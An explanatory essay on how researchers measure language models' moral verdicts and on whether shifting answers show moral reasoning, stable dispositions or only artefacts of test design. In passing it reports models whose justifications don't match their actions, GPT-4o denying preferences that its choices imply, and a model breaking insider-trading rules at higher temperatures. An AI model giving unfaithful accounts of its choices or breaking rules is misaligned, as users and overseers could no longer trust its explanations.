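# Do shifts in a language model's moral answers show how it reasons or what moral framework it holds?

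## What is measured and what is claimed

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. If a user describes what somebody did and asks whether it was wrong, the chatbot will usually give a verdict. Researchers have been collecting these verdicts since about 2020, partly because people now ask chatbots for moral advice and partly because companies let language models act on their own where a bad choice can hurt someone.

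A common way to study a model's moral answers is to change something in the question and see whether the answer changes. For example, a model might condemn a lie told for profit but excuse the same lie told to protect a friend. Researchers have concluded from such results that a model holds certain moral principles, leans towards one ethical theory, or reasons about right and wrong. The result itself is only a difference between two sets of answers, and some of these conclusions require much more inference from that difference than others.

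*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts. Only 33 also asked the models to justify their verdicts, and only 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

### How a language model produces a verdict

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. A moral verdict can come down to a single step. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The verdict is the difference between the probabilities the model gives to "justified" and "wrong" at this point.

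The software usually picks each token partly by chance, and the temperature setting controls how much. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. The same prompt can therefore produce different verdicts on different runs, so a model's answer to a moral question is best described as a rate, such as "wrong" in 80 runs out of 100. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran an insider-trading scenario 300 times at each of eleven temperatures on seven models. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature.

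Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, from which it picks up regularities in what people have written about right and wrong. In post-training, they adjust it towards the kind of answer they want, often by having human annotators compare answers and favouring the ones the annotators prefer. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, points out that this can bias the model towards agreement and socially desirable answers. The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's text and can change its moral answers further.

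Some runs yield no verdict because the model declines to judge or answers in a form that the researchers' software cannot read. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) notes that many apparent refusals were formatting failures, and that subtle differences in the prompt could have a fairly large effect on the response rate. How researchers count these runs can change the measured share of each verdict. Suppose a model answers "acceptable" in 20 runs out of 100 and "wrong" in 80. If a new prompt turns 40 of the "wrong" answers into refusals and the researchers discard refusals, the share of "acceptable" rises from 20% to 33%, although the number of "acceptable" answers is still 20.

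### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, researchers present a case (the base), change one feature of the prompt (the variant), and compare the verdicts. They may make a morally relevant change, meaning a change to the case that could justify a different verdict, such as whether someone consented. They may change a detail that should make no difference, such as the weather. Or they may keep the case the same and change the elicitation protocol, which is the way they request the answer. The protocol includes the labels, the order of the options, the place of the instructions, and whether the model must choose from a list or may write freely.

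Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used this design on a large scale in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it could not tell. They ran every original case three times and took the most frequent verdict as the reference. They then ran eleven altered versions of each case. One version changed a trivial detail, another retold the story in the third person, and another added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

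The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes category after the prompt changes. The noise floor is how often a model's verdict changes when researchers repeat the same prompt. In this study, the verdict varied across three runs of the original case 3.9% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, averaging 8.3% over the four models. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute largely to noise.

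That comparison uses a noise floor that is somewhat too high, because three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one further run is to differ from their majority. If two verdicts compete and one of them has probability p, the three runs fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p). A further run differs from their majority with probability p(1 − p)(1 + 4p(1 − p)), which is between one third and two thirds as large. By this calculation, the noise floor comparable to the flip rate averages roughly 3% to 6%, and the trivial edits probably did change some verdicts, though not many.

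A flip rate records only whether a verdict crossed a boundary. To see how far it moved, researchers run each version many times and compare the rates. The size of the shift is

shift = p(variant) − p(base),

where p is the share of runs that give a chosen verdict. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, used this measure on DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. Short cues, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one of two groups, shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across three sets of test questions. Running the base prompts a second time, with no cue, shifted them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Here the noise floor is on the same scale as the shift, and the shift is plainly larger.

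Shift size and flip rate can give opposite impressions. Suppose researchers count a model's verdict as "acceptable" if it gives that answer in more than 50% of runs. In one invented case, a mother reads her teenage son's private messages because she is worried about him, and the model answers "acceptable" in 20% of runs. Adding the sentence "He had once told her that she could look at his phone" raises the rate to 32%. In a second case, a man tells a friend what a colleague earns, and a similar addition raises the rate from 48% to 52%. Only the second addition flips the verdict, although it shifts the rate by 4 percentage points, compared with 12 in the first case.

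| Case | p(base) | p(variant) | Shift | Flip at 0.5? | Chance that one base answer and one variant answer differ | Chance that two base answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and phone | 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.12 | No | 39% | 32% |
| Colleague's salary | 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.04 | Yes | 50% | 50% |

The answer flips in the salary case, where the shift is 4 points, but not in the mother's case, where it is 12. The last two columns give the result if the researchers run each version only once. In the salary case, the two answers will differ half the time, but so will two answers to the very same prompt, so a flip is almost no evidence that the added sentence had an effect. The 12-point shift takes about 105 runs of each version to reach two standard errors, and the 4-point shift takes about 1,250.

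In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between answers to one question, from data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over many runs reduces only prediction noise. A thousand runs of the mother's case would estimate its two rates quite precisely but would not show how the model answers about other parents.

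### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists have long faced similar problems in testing people, and two of their concepts carry over. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when it should. Lin's example of its absence is a thermometer that gives a healthy person three readings in a row, one normal, one feverish and one far too low. Lin distinguishes three forms:

- test–retest reliability, which is agreement when researchers repeat the same prompt (a high noise floor means that it is poor);
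- parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between differently worded versions of one question;
- internal consistency, which is agreement among several questions about the same thing, for example several cases that turn on permission.

If a moral verdict changes because the relevant facts have changed, the change does not count against the test's reliability.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property researchers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality, and applies it to abstract abilities of language models, such as "reasoning". A test can be reliable and still lack construct validity. In another of Lin's examples, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but that reading isn't the water's temperature.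 Similarly, a model that always picks the first option would have perfect test–retest reliability on a moral questionnaire, but its answers would show response bias, a tendency to pick a certain label or position whatever the question.

Lin also draws on a strict account of validity, under which a test is valid only if the property it measures exists in the thing tested and changes in that property cause changes in the score. This condition is demanding for moral verdicts, because researchers cannot assume that a language model has a moral framework and must show that it does.

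### Five claims

Researchers could make at least five claims on the strength of the mother's case:

1. The outputs moved.
2. The changed feature moved them.
3. The model has a stable disposition.
4. A moral framework organises its verdicts.
5. The model reasons morally.

The researchers need enough runs to tell 20% from 32% before they can say that the outputs changed. They need further evidence to say that the son's permission caused the change, because the added sentence also made the prompt longer, put a friendly remark next to the question, and may have suggested that mother and son get on well. Lin lists unintended inferences about background among the threats to experiments of this kind. A control sentence would help, such as "He had once told her that she could borrow his bicycle". If that sentence raises the rate just as much, permission to look at the phone was not the cause. Blandfort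 and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing informative cues with irrelevant ones of similar grammar.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across a stated range of circumstances. Even if the permission passes the control, its effect might vanish when the researchers replace the labels "acceptable" and "wrong" with A and B. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling this slight can change verdicts. To claim a disposition, the researchers need to show that the effect recurs under new wording, labels and temperatures, and in other cases of permission if the claim covers them. The range is easy to overestimate. Libert and colleagues scored nine models from 0 to 1 for coherent behaviour in three scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when it monitored a chemical leak but 0.21 when it answered customers of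 a financial service.

A moral framework is a set of principles or priorities that organises verdicts across many cases, including new ones. A model's tendency to give weight to permission could be an isolated habit. If it comes from a principle of respect for personal choice, the model should also give less weight to permission given under threat, and it should not treat the son's permission as covering secrets his friends told him. The researchers would have to state such predictions in advance and show that the principle predicts new verdicts better than both a rival principle and a plain list of the model's habits.

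Moral reasoning means reaching a verdict through steps in which moral considerations affect the result. A model's verdicts can fit a moral framework perfectly without any such steps. For example, a strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effect on total well-being, could write down a verdict for each of a million cases, and a program could look them up. The program's verdicts would all fit utilitarianism, although it did no moral reasoning to produce them.

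Someone can also reason about a moral question without holding a moral framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied Paris who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He could have weighed the two options directly against each other, without any general principle about filial duty or patriotism. Moral particularists hold that there are no defensible moral principles, but they can still think carefully about what to do. So the framework claim and the reasoning claim both go beyond a claim about disposition, but neither implies the other.

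The two may also separate in practice. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), which included GPT-5 among its models, found that accuracy on moral cases fell by 7 percentage points when models were held to one consistent framework and improved when they deliberated in a structured way across several. This is suggestive at most, because accuracy is not the same thing as reasoning.

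### Thin and thick moral reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what counts as moral reasoning, even in people. *What Is Moral Reasoning?* (Saunders, 2015) collects their definitions. One includes any systematic mental process, conscious or not, that draws implications from premises about what people may or should do. Another includes only conscious, intentional and effortful thought. Saunders objects that most theorists simply stipulate a definition, which then settles how large a role reasoning plays in moral judgment. The same could easily happen with language models.

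The term can be used in a thin or a thick sense. In the thin sense, a system reasons morally if moral considerations affect the result through the steps that lead to it. In the thick sense, the system must also understand those considerations as reasons. For example, it must understand that the son's permission counts in favour of what his mother did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the thick sense when it describes a reasoner as "responsibly guided by her assessments of her reasons". The thick sense is also close to what some researchers call moral competence, which they distinguish from moral performance, or only giving appropriate answers.

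Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, offer a definition that is easier to use in experiments, made up of four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these against each other, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. To test the first two, they asked models to write a marking scheme for the analysis of a moral case, and compared the result with schemes written by professional philosophers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. Four much smaller models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 81% to 86%. However, the smaller models' free-form analyses of the same cases scored only 54% to 58%, compared with 68% to 72% for the larger three.

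Listing the considerations is evidently much easier for a model than organising them into an analysis, and Zhu and Lazar treat the lists as a demonstration of knowledge. Even thin reasoning requires that the considerations helped to produce the verdict, and neither a list nor a good written justification establishes that. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of mature moral thought, regardless of model size or prompting method, and that some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

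## The view that regular choices reveal moral values

Because a model's written justification may not match its choice, some researchers study only the choices. Economists have long done the same with people. If a commuter keeps taking a slower train with a better view, economists infer that she values the view more than the time she would save on a faster one. Defenders of this approach argue that researchers can infer a language model's values in the same way, provided that its choices stay much the same however the question is put, fit into a single ranking, and allow good predictions of further choices. The ranking then describes the model's values. Defenders add that we say people have principles even though nobody can observe those directly either.

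### Averaging over ways of asking

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early large study of this kind, gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 were among the most capable models tested, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In 687 scenarios one action is clearly better, such as staying on a marathon course instead of taking a shortcut. In the other 680 neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

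Scherrer and colleagues asked the model each wording of a scenario's question at temperature 1, ten times if the scenario was ambiguous and five times if it was clear. A program matched each reply to one of the two actions, so that "A" and "I refuse to assist" could count as the same choice. The share of valid replies matched to an action is an estimate of its action likelihood.

They repeated this for six forms of the question. Three templates asked the model to give a letter, to repeat its chosen action in words, or to say yes or no to a comparison of the two actions, and each template came in both orders. The marginal action likelihood is the average over the forms:

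p(action) = Σ p(z) × p(action | z),

where z is a form of the question and p(z) is the weight it receives. Scherrer and colleagues gave every form the same weight, 1/6. Suppose that a model refuses the mother's request at these invented rates:

| Template | "Refuse" comes first | "Refuse" comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Give a letter | 90% | 60% |
| Repeat the action | 90% | 80% |
| Say yes or no | 60% | 40% |

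The average is 70%. A researcher who used only the first form would have reported 90%, and one who used only the last would have concluded that the model leans towards helping. Each action comes first equally often, so neither gains an advantage in the average from its position.

A position bias still weakens the measured preference. For example, a model might pick the first option regardless of its content half of the time, and otherwise refuse in 80% of runs. It would then refuse in 90% of runs when "refuse" comes first and in 40% when it comes second. The average, 65%, still shows a preference for refusing, but a much weaker one than 80%.

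The result also depends on which forms the researchers include. Without the yes-or-no template, the average in the table would be 80% instead of 70%. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that different weights can lead to different conclusions. All six forms describe the scenario in the same words and ask for one of two actions, so averaging cannot remove any effect of that description or of the forced choice.

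The average also does not show whether a model is indifferent or just has a habit of picking the option in a certain position. A model that always picks the first option scores 50%, and so does a model that picks each action half the time in every form. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also measured how closely a model's choice probabilities agree across forms and how uncertain the model is within a single form. The model that always picks the first option is completely certain within each form but as inconsistent as possible across forms, while the indifferent model is as uncertain as possible within each form but perfectly consistent across them.

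Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were undecided in the ambiguous ones. But seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, had clear preferences even in the ambiguous ones, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models also agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair, and all four favoured refusing the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement.

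These preferences are fairly good evidence of dispositions, since they held across six forms of the question in cases where common sense does not settle the answer, but they could still be 680 unrelated habits.

### From choices to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times. The 23 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, which have all since been replaced.

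In decision theory, an agent's preferences form a ranking only if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold for a finite list of outcomes, one can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the preferred outcome in any pair has the higher number.

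Take three ways for a town to spend a donation: a hospital ward, a school library or a fountain. Two imaginary models choose as follows:

| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ward over library | 80% | 80% |
| Library over fountain | 70% | 70% |
| Ward over fountain | 90% | 40% |

Model 1 ranks the ward first, the library second and the fountain third, which the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent. Model 2 usually picks the ward over the library, the library over the fountain, and the fountain over the ward. No set of numbers can represent that pattern, because the first two choices require the ward's number to be higher than the fountain's, and the third requires it to be lower.

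Since a model's answers vary between runs, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

The function Φ turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84%. If the square root is 1 for every pair in the town example, a rate of 80% means the ward is 0.84 above the library, and a rate of 70% means the library is 0.52 above the fountain. The ward should therefore be about 1.37 above the fountain, and the model should choose the ward 91% of the time. Model 1's rate of 90% is close to this, while Model 2's rate of 40% is far below it.

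Mazeika and colleagues report that all three measures of coherence improved as models became larger and more capable. The models preferred one outcome more decisively across different presentations, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness. The fitted utilities matched the models' choices more accurately, and the probability of a circle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models. That probability would be 25% if a model chose between each pair by tossing a coin, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles.

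Many of the outcomes have little to do with morality. The more clearly moral results come from asking about different numbers of lives and calculating how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist's life about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked directly. They see this as a reason to study many choices, which can bring out priorities that a direct question would miss. But the denial and the choices are both answers to prompts, so the claim that only the choices express the model's values needs further argument.

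### Can a stable pattern be a value?

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends an account of belief that would help justify inferring values from choices. According to superficialism, what someone believes depends entirely on how she acts and would act, her conscious experiences, and the further thoughts she is disposed to have. Her brain's structure matters only because it supports this pattern. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which is just a disposition to act and react as extraverts do. One of his examples, the belief that your children's happiness is more important than their grades, is close to a moral value.

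Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of belief, so a model without it would be a borderline case at best. He therefore proposes a second concept, belief*, which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

- it consistently affirms P when someone asks;
- it often brings P in when P is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it;
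- it draws the obvious conclusions from P;
- it keeps doing all this unless it receives evidence against P.

A model with the belief* that it is acceptable to lie to protect a friend from violence would say so in a survey. It would also apply that belief* when a user asks what to tell a friend's violent ex-husband, and it would not condemn the same lie in a short story an hour later. A forced-choice survey tests the first of these three conditions and part of the third. Under superficialism, researchers can therefore infer values from a pattern of behaviour, but they need a much wider pattern than Scherrer and colleagues or Mazeika and colleagues collected.

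Schwitzgebel himself judged in 2025 that language models did not generally meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles above eggs and sometimes the reverse, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers about the periodic table. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and noted that the situation was changing fast.

A superficialist could treat a moral framework as a very broad pattern of the same type, without looking for principles stored inside the model. This would not settle whether the model reasons. The program that looks up a utilitarian verdict for each of a million cases has too narrow a pattern to count as having a framework, because it only gives verdicts and draws no conclusions from them. If its programmers extended it to cover everything a convinced utilitarian would say and do, a superficialist could credit it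 with a utilitarian framework (or at least a framework*), but it would still look up its answers.

Superficialism is also a minority position. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Schwitzgebel that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists, who hold that belief depends on something inside the believer's head. Language model researchers have still taken an interest in Schwitzgebel's account, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites it.

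Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model. They ask when a pattern in its internal numerical states deserves to be called a belief, and propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the internal pattern separates true from false sentences on subjects where the model should know the answer.
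- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, extends to combinations of sentences, and stays the same when a sentence is rephrased.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output, so that changing the pattern changes the answer in the appropriate way.

These criteria concern factual beliefs and need some adapting for morality. Accuracy requires questions with settled answers, which contested moral questions lack, although the 687 clear scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues would be a reasonable start. Uniformity is closest to the idea of a framework, because a principle about consent should apply in the same way in medicine, business and friendship.

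*Utility Engineering* relies most on coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein argue is too weak by itself. An internal pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracks the truth. Similarly, a model could give coherent moral verdicts by tracking what most people would condemn. It would then have useful knowledge about people, but it might not hold those values itself.

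Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. One of their reasons is that models did little except produce text, which is less true now that companies use them as agents. Their other reason, which still applies, is that economists can pay people for honest answers, but it is unclear that a model would care about money. A broad enough pattern of behaviour would be enough for Schwitzgebel, but Herrmann and Levinstein would treat it as evidence to check against the model's internal states. They accept that many theories of belief require no such check, but defend theirs as more useful for language models.

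### Newer evidence of stable priorities

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared the answers with people's choices in earlier studies. They presented the work at a conference in June 2026, but the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, are older.

In one experiment, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gives eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. DeepSeek V3 and R1 consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose the lighter drinker. The 289 people in the comparison group also tended to favour the young, but sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. In a university news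 article by Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini says the models fixate on one factor, while people balance several.

Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' pattern to a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The first letter decides the order of two words, and later letters matter only if the first is the same. The rule "younger first" matches DeepSeek's choice in all 16 pairs where the ages differ, which is good evidence for the view that regular choices reveal priorities.

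The models were also more uniform than people. In a separate set of 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. In several cases that divide people, most models consistently favoured the patient whom most people did not choose, so Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the differences are stable and not due to noise. Some of the uniformity may come from the procedure, because the models could see their own earlier answers, though the researchers also ran checks in which they could not.

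A small amount of training changed these priorities. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-source models on 3,960 human decisions, after which Qwen3 14B matched people's choices in 77% of new cases, up from 58%. A decision tree, a simple sequence of yes-or-no rules, reached 78%, so a program can evidently reproduce a population's priorities quite well without having values of its own.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, make a broader claim about 106 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and asked each one in 625 contexts that varied factors such as economic pressure and social norms. They converted the answers into scores for ten values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including power, tradition and benevolence. They define "LLM values"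 as a stable structure of preferences that shows in a model's judgments across contexts.

On these scores, most advanced models were close to one another, at or beyond the edge of the human range. They were closest to a group, about a tenth of the people surveyed, that scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have a concentrated and stable core of values.

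The results support a weaker conclusion. Any set of answers has an average, so a model will have a "core" in that sense even if its answers vary wildly. How far the answers spread around that average matters more. Zhang and colleagues describe the closed-source models as more concentrated than the open-source ones, but their reported average spread is larger for the closed-source models (0.159, compared with 0.110). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had the widest spreads of the models listed. When Zhang and colleagues tried to change the ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, a prompt was enough in most cases. Some of their evidence that models resist correction shows a stable disposition but hardly a value, since it comes from a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 repeatedly chose the wrong emoji for a tweet.

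The study suggests that models have different average tendencies, which show up across many contexts. To find out whether these tendencies amount to a moral framework, researchers would have to test whether a model's scores predict its verdicts on moral cases outside the survey.

### Is a utility function too easy to fit?

A common objection to *Utility Engineering* is that the fitted utilities merely redescribe the choices. Any complete and transitive set of choices from a finite list has a utility function, whatever produced the choices. For example, a program that always picked the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet would have no values, but its choices would be complete and transitive (they would never form a circle). A utility function fitted to some of those choices would also predict most of the others.

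Defenders can reply that coherence over a long list is still a substantial finding. With ten outcomes, only about one in ten million possible patterns of pairwise choices contains no circle, so a model that answered haphazardly would almost certainly produce one. The alphabet program shows that an irrelevant rule could also produce coherent choices, but Mazeika and colleagues ran several further tests that make such rules a less likely explanation.

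Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained similar. If the models had been choosing alphabetically, their rankings would have changed with the language. The researchers also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. There is no reason to expect this of alphabetical choices. In another test, models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal states, with greater accuracy in larger models.

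These tests are good evidence against the claim that the utilities only redescribe one set of forced choices, but weaker evidence that the utilities are the model's own values. A model that estimated how much a typical writer would like each outcome could pass all of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models grow, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. That would also fit with the models estimating a typical writer's preferences. The result from internal states shows that those states contain information about utility. To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, researchers would also have to alter that information and see whether the choices change accordingly.

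Mazeika and colleagues' explanation of position bias has a similar gap. When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two options, it often answers "A" in both orders of presentation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because the utilities fit better when they average the two orders and count such pairs as 50–50. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model merely defaulted to one letter whenever the content of the options did not determine its answer.

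Later studies have tested the approach more strictly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) set aside 5% of the pairs to check the fitted utilities and reported a gap between those utilities and what models do. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used graded versions of an outcome and noted that preferences can move mostly in the right direction but still reverse too often to preserve the full order.

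Even a ranking that passed every such test could fit more than one moral principle. DeepSeek's choices in the kidney experiment fit both an absolute rule that the younger patient always comes first and a points system that gives 4 points for being young, 2 for being healthy and 1 for drinking rarely. Under the points system, every young patient would have at least 4 points and no old patient more than 3, so the younger one would always win. Only the points system allows a trade-off between age and health, though it gives age a large weight. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases outside the original eight types of patient, such as a choice between a very sick 30-year-old and a healthy 32-year-old.

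## The view that scores reflect the test more than the model

A ranking describes a model's priorities only if the model chose options for their content. If it mostly responded to their labels or positions, researchers could still fit a neat profile to its answers, but that profile would result from the test's design. Critics argue that many published moral and psychological profiles of language models arose this way. They rely mainly on two pieces of work, one about self-driving cars and one about personality and risk-taking.

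### The Moral Machine experiment

In the Moral Machine experiment, people from 233 countries made 40 million decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Each scenario offered two outcomes, and someone died in both. For instance, the car could drive on and kill three pedestrians crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2, all of which are now obsolete. A program generated 50,000 scenarios, and GPT-4 answered 10,000 of them. The scenarios varied the number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status of the characters, whether they were obeying the law, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Each model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2" to say which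 outcome was "better for autonomous driving".

To measure how much each attribute mattered, Takemoto used the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is

AMCE = P(model spares the group | group is young) − P(model spares the group | group is old),

averaged over all the other attributes. If one group is young and the other old, and the model spares the young group in 70% of scenarios, the AMCE is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A score of 0 means that age makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that the model always spares the young. Because the program varies the other attributes at random, their effects should cancel out, which leaves the effect of age.

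Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's. Llama 2 favoured passengers and people of high status. Takemoto concluded that the results "elucidate the ethical frameworks of LLMs", a claim about the models' moral frameworks based on shifts in their answers.

One of the study's results should have raised doubts about this. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving smaller groups, so Takemoto asked it to explain some of these choices. It often answered that fewer people would die, although its choice would kill more. It gave the same explanation when the two groups were equal in size.

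### An imbalance between the labels

The AMCE isolates the effect of an attribute only if the attribute's values appear equally often under each label. Oh and Demberg found that they did not. Choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group in about 75% of the scenarios that set a larger group against a smaller one. The figure was also about 75% for pets, the old, men, the fit and people of high status in the scenarios that varied those attributes. Passengers always appeared under one label and pedestrians under the other.

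The effect on the scores is easy to calculate. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks "Case 1" with probability q, and let s be the share of scenarios in which "Case 1" spares the group of interest. The model then spares that group with probability sq + (1 − s)(1 − q). Subtracting the probability that it spares the other group gives

AMCE = (2s − 1)(2q − 1).

In a balanced test, s is 0.5 and the score is 0 for any q. When s is 0.75, a model that always picks "Case 1" scores 0.5. The table compares two such models with people, using human scores from a follow-up study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024).

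| Preference | Always "Case 1" | Always "Case 2" | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters over fewer | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Humans over pets | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Young over old | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| High status over low | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Fit over unfit | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Women over men | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Neither model has any moral preferences, but both would appear to have strong ones, and the two would seem to disagree about everything.

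### New labels, opposite preferences

Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 almost exactly. They then gave the model the same scenarios in three other formats. In one, they reversed the labels, so that the first outcome was "Case 2" and the second "Case 1". In another, they kept the labels in order and swapped the outcomes. In the third, they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)".

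When "Case 2" came first, Llama 2 strongly favoured "Case 1", whatever it contained. When the cases were labelled with letters instead, it almost always either picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Nearly all of its estimated preferences reversed, so a researcher who had started with letters would have published roughly the opposite moral profile.

The imbalance explains the profile under letters very well, since a model that always picks the second option would get the "Always 'Case 2'" scores. It explains the original profile less well. Five of Llama 2's six original preferences pointed the same way as the "Always 'Case 1'" column, and the model was close to neutral on the sixth, species. But it picked "Case 1" in only 53% of its valid answers. If that habit were uniform across scenarios, the formula would give scores of about 0.03, so the habit must have been much stronger in some scenarios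 than in others, or the content must have mattered too.

Oh and Demberg then generated a balanced set of scenarios and tested more models. One version of OLMo, a small open-source model, answered "Case 2" 99% of the time, and its scores on many attributes were now close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto reported.

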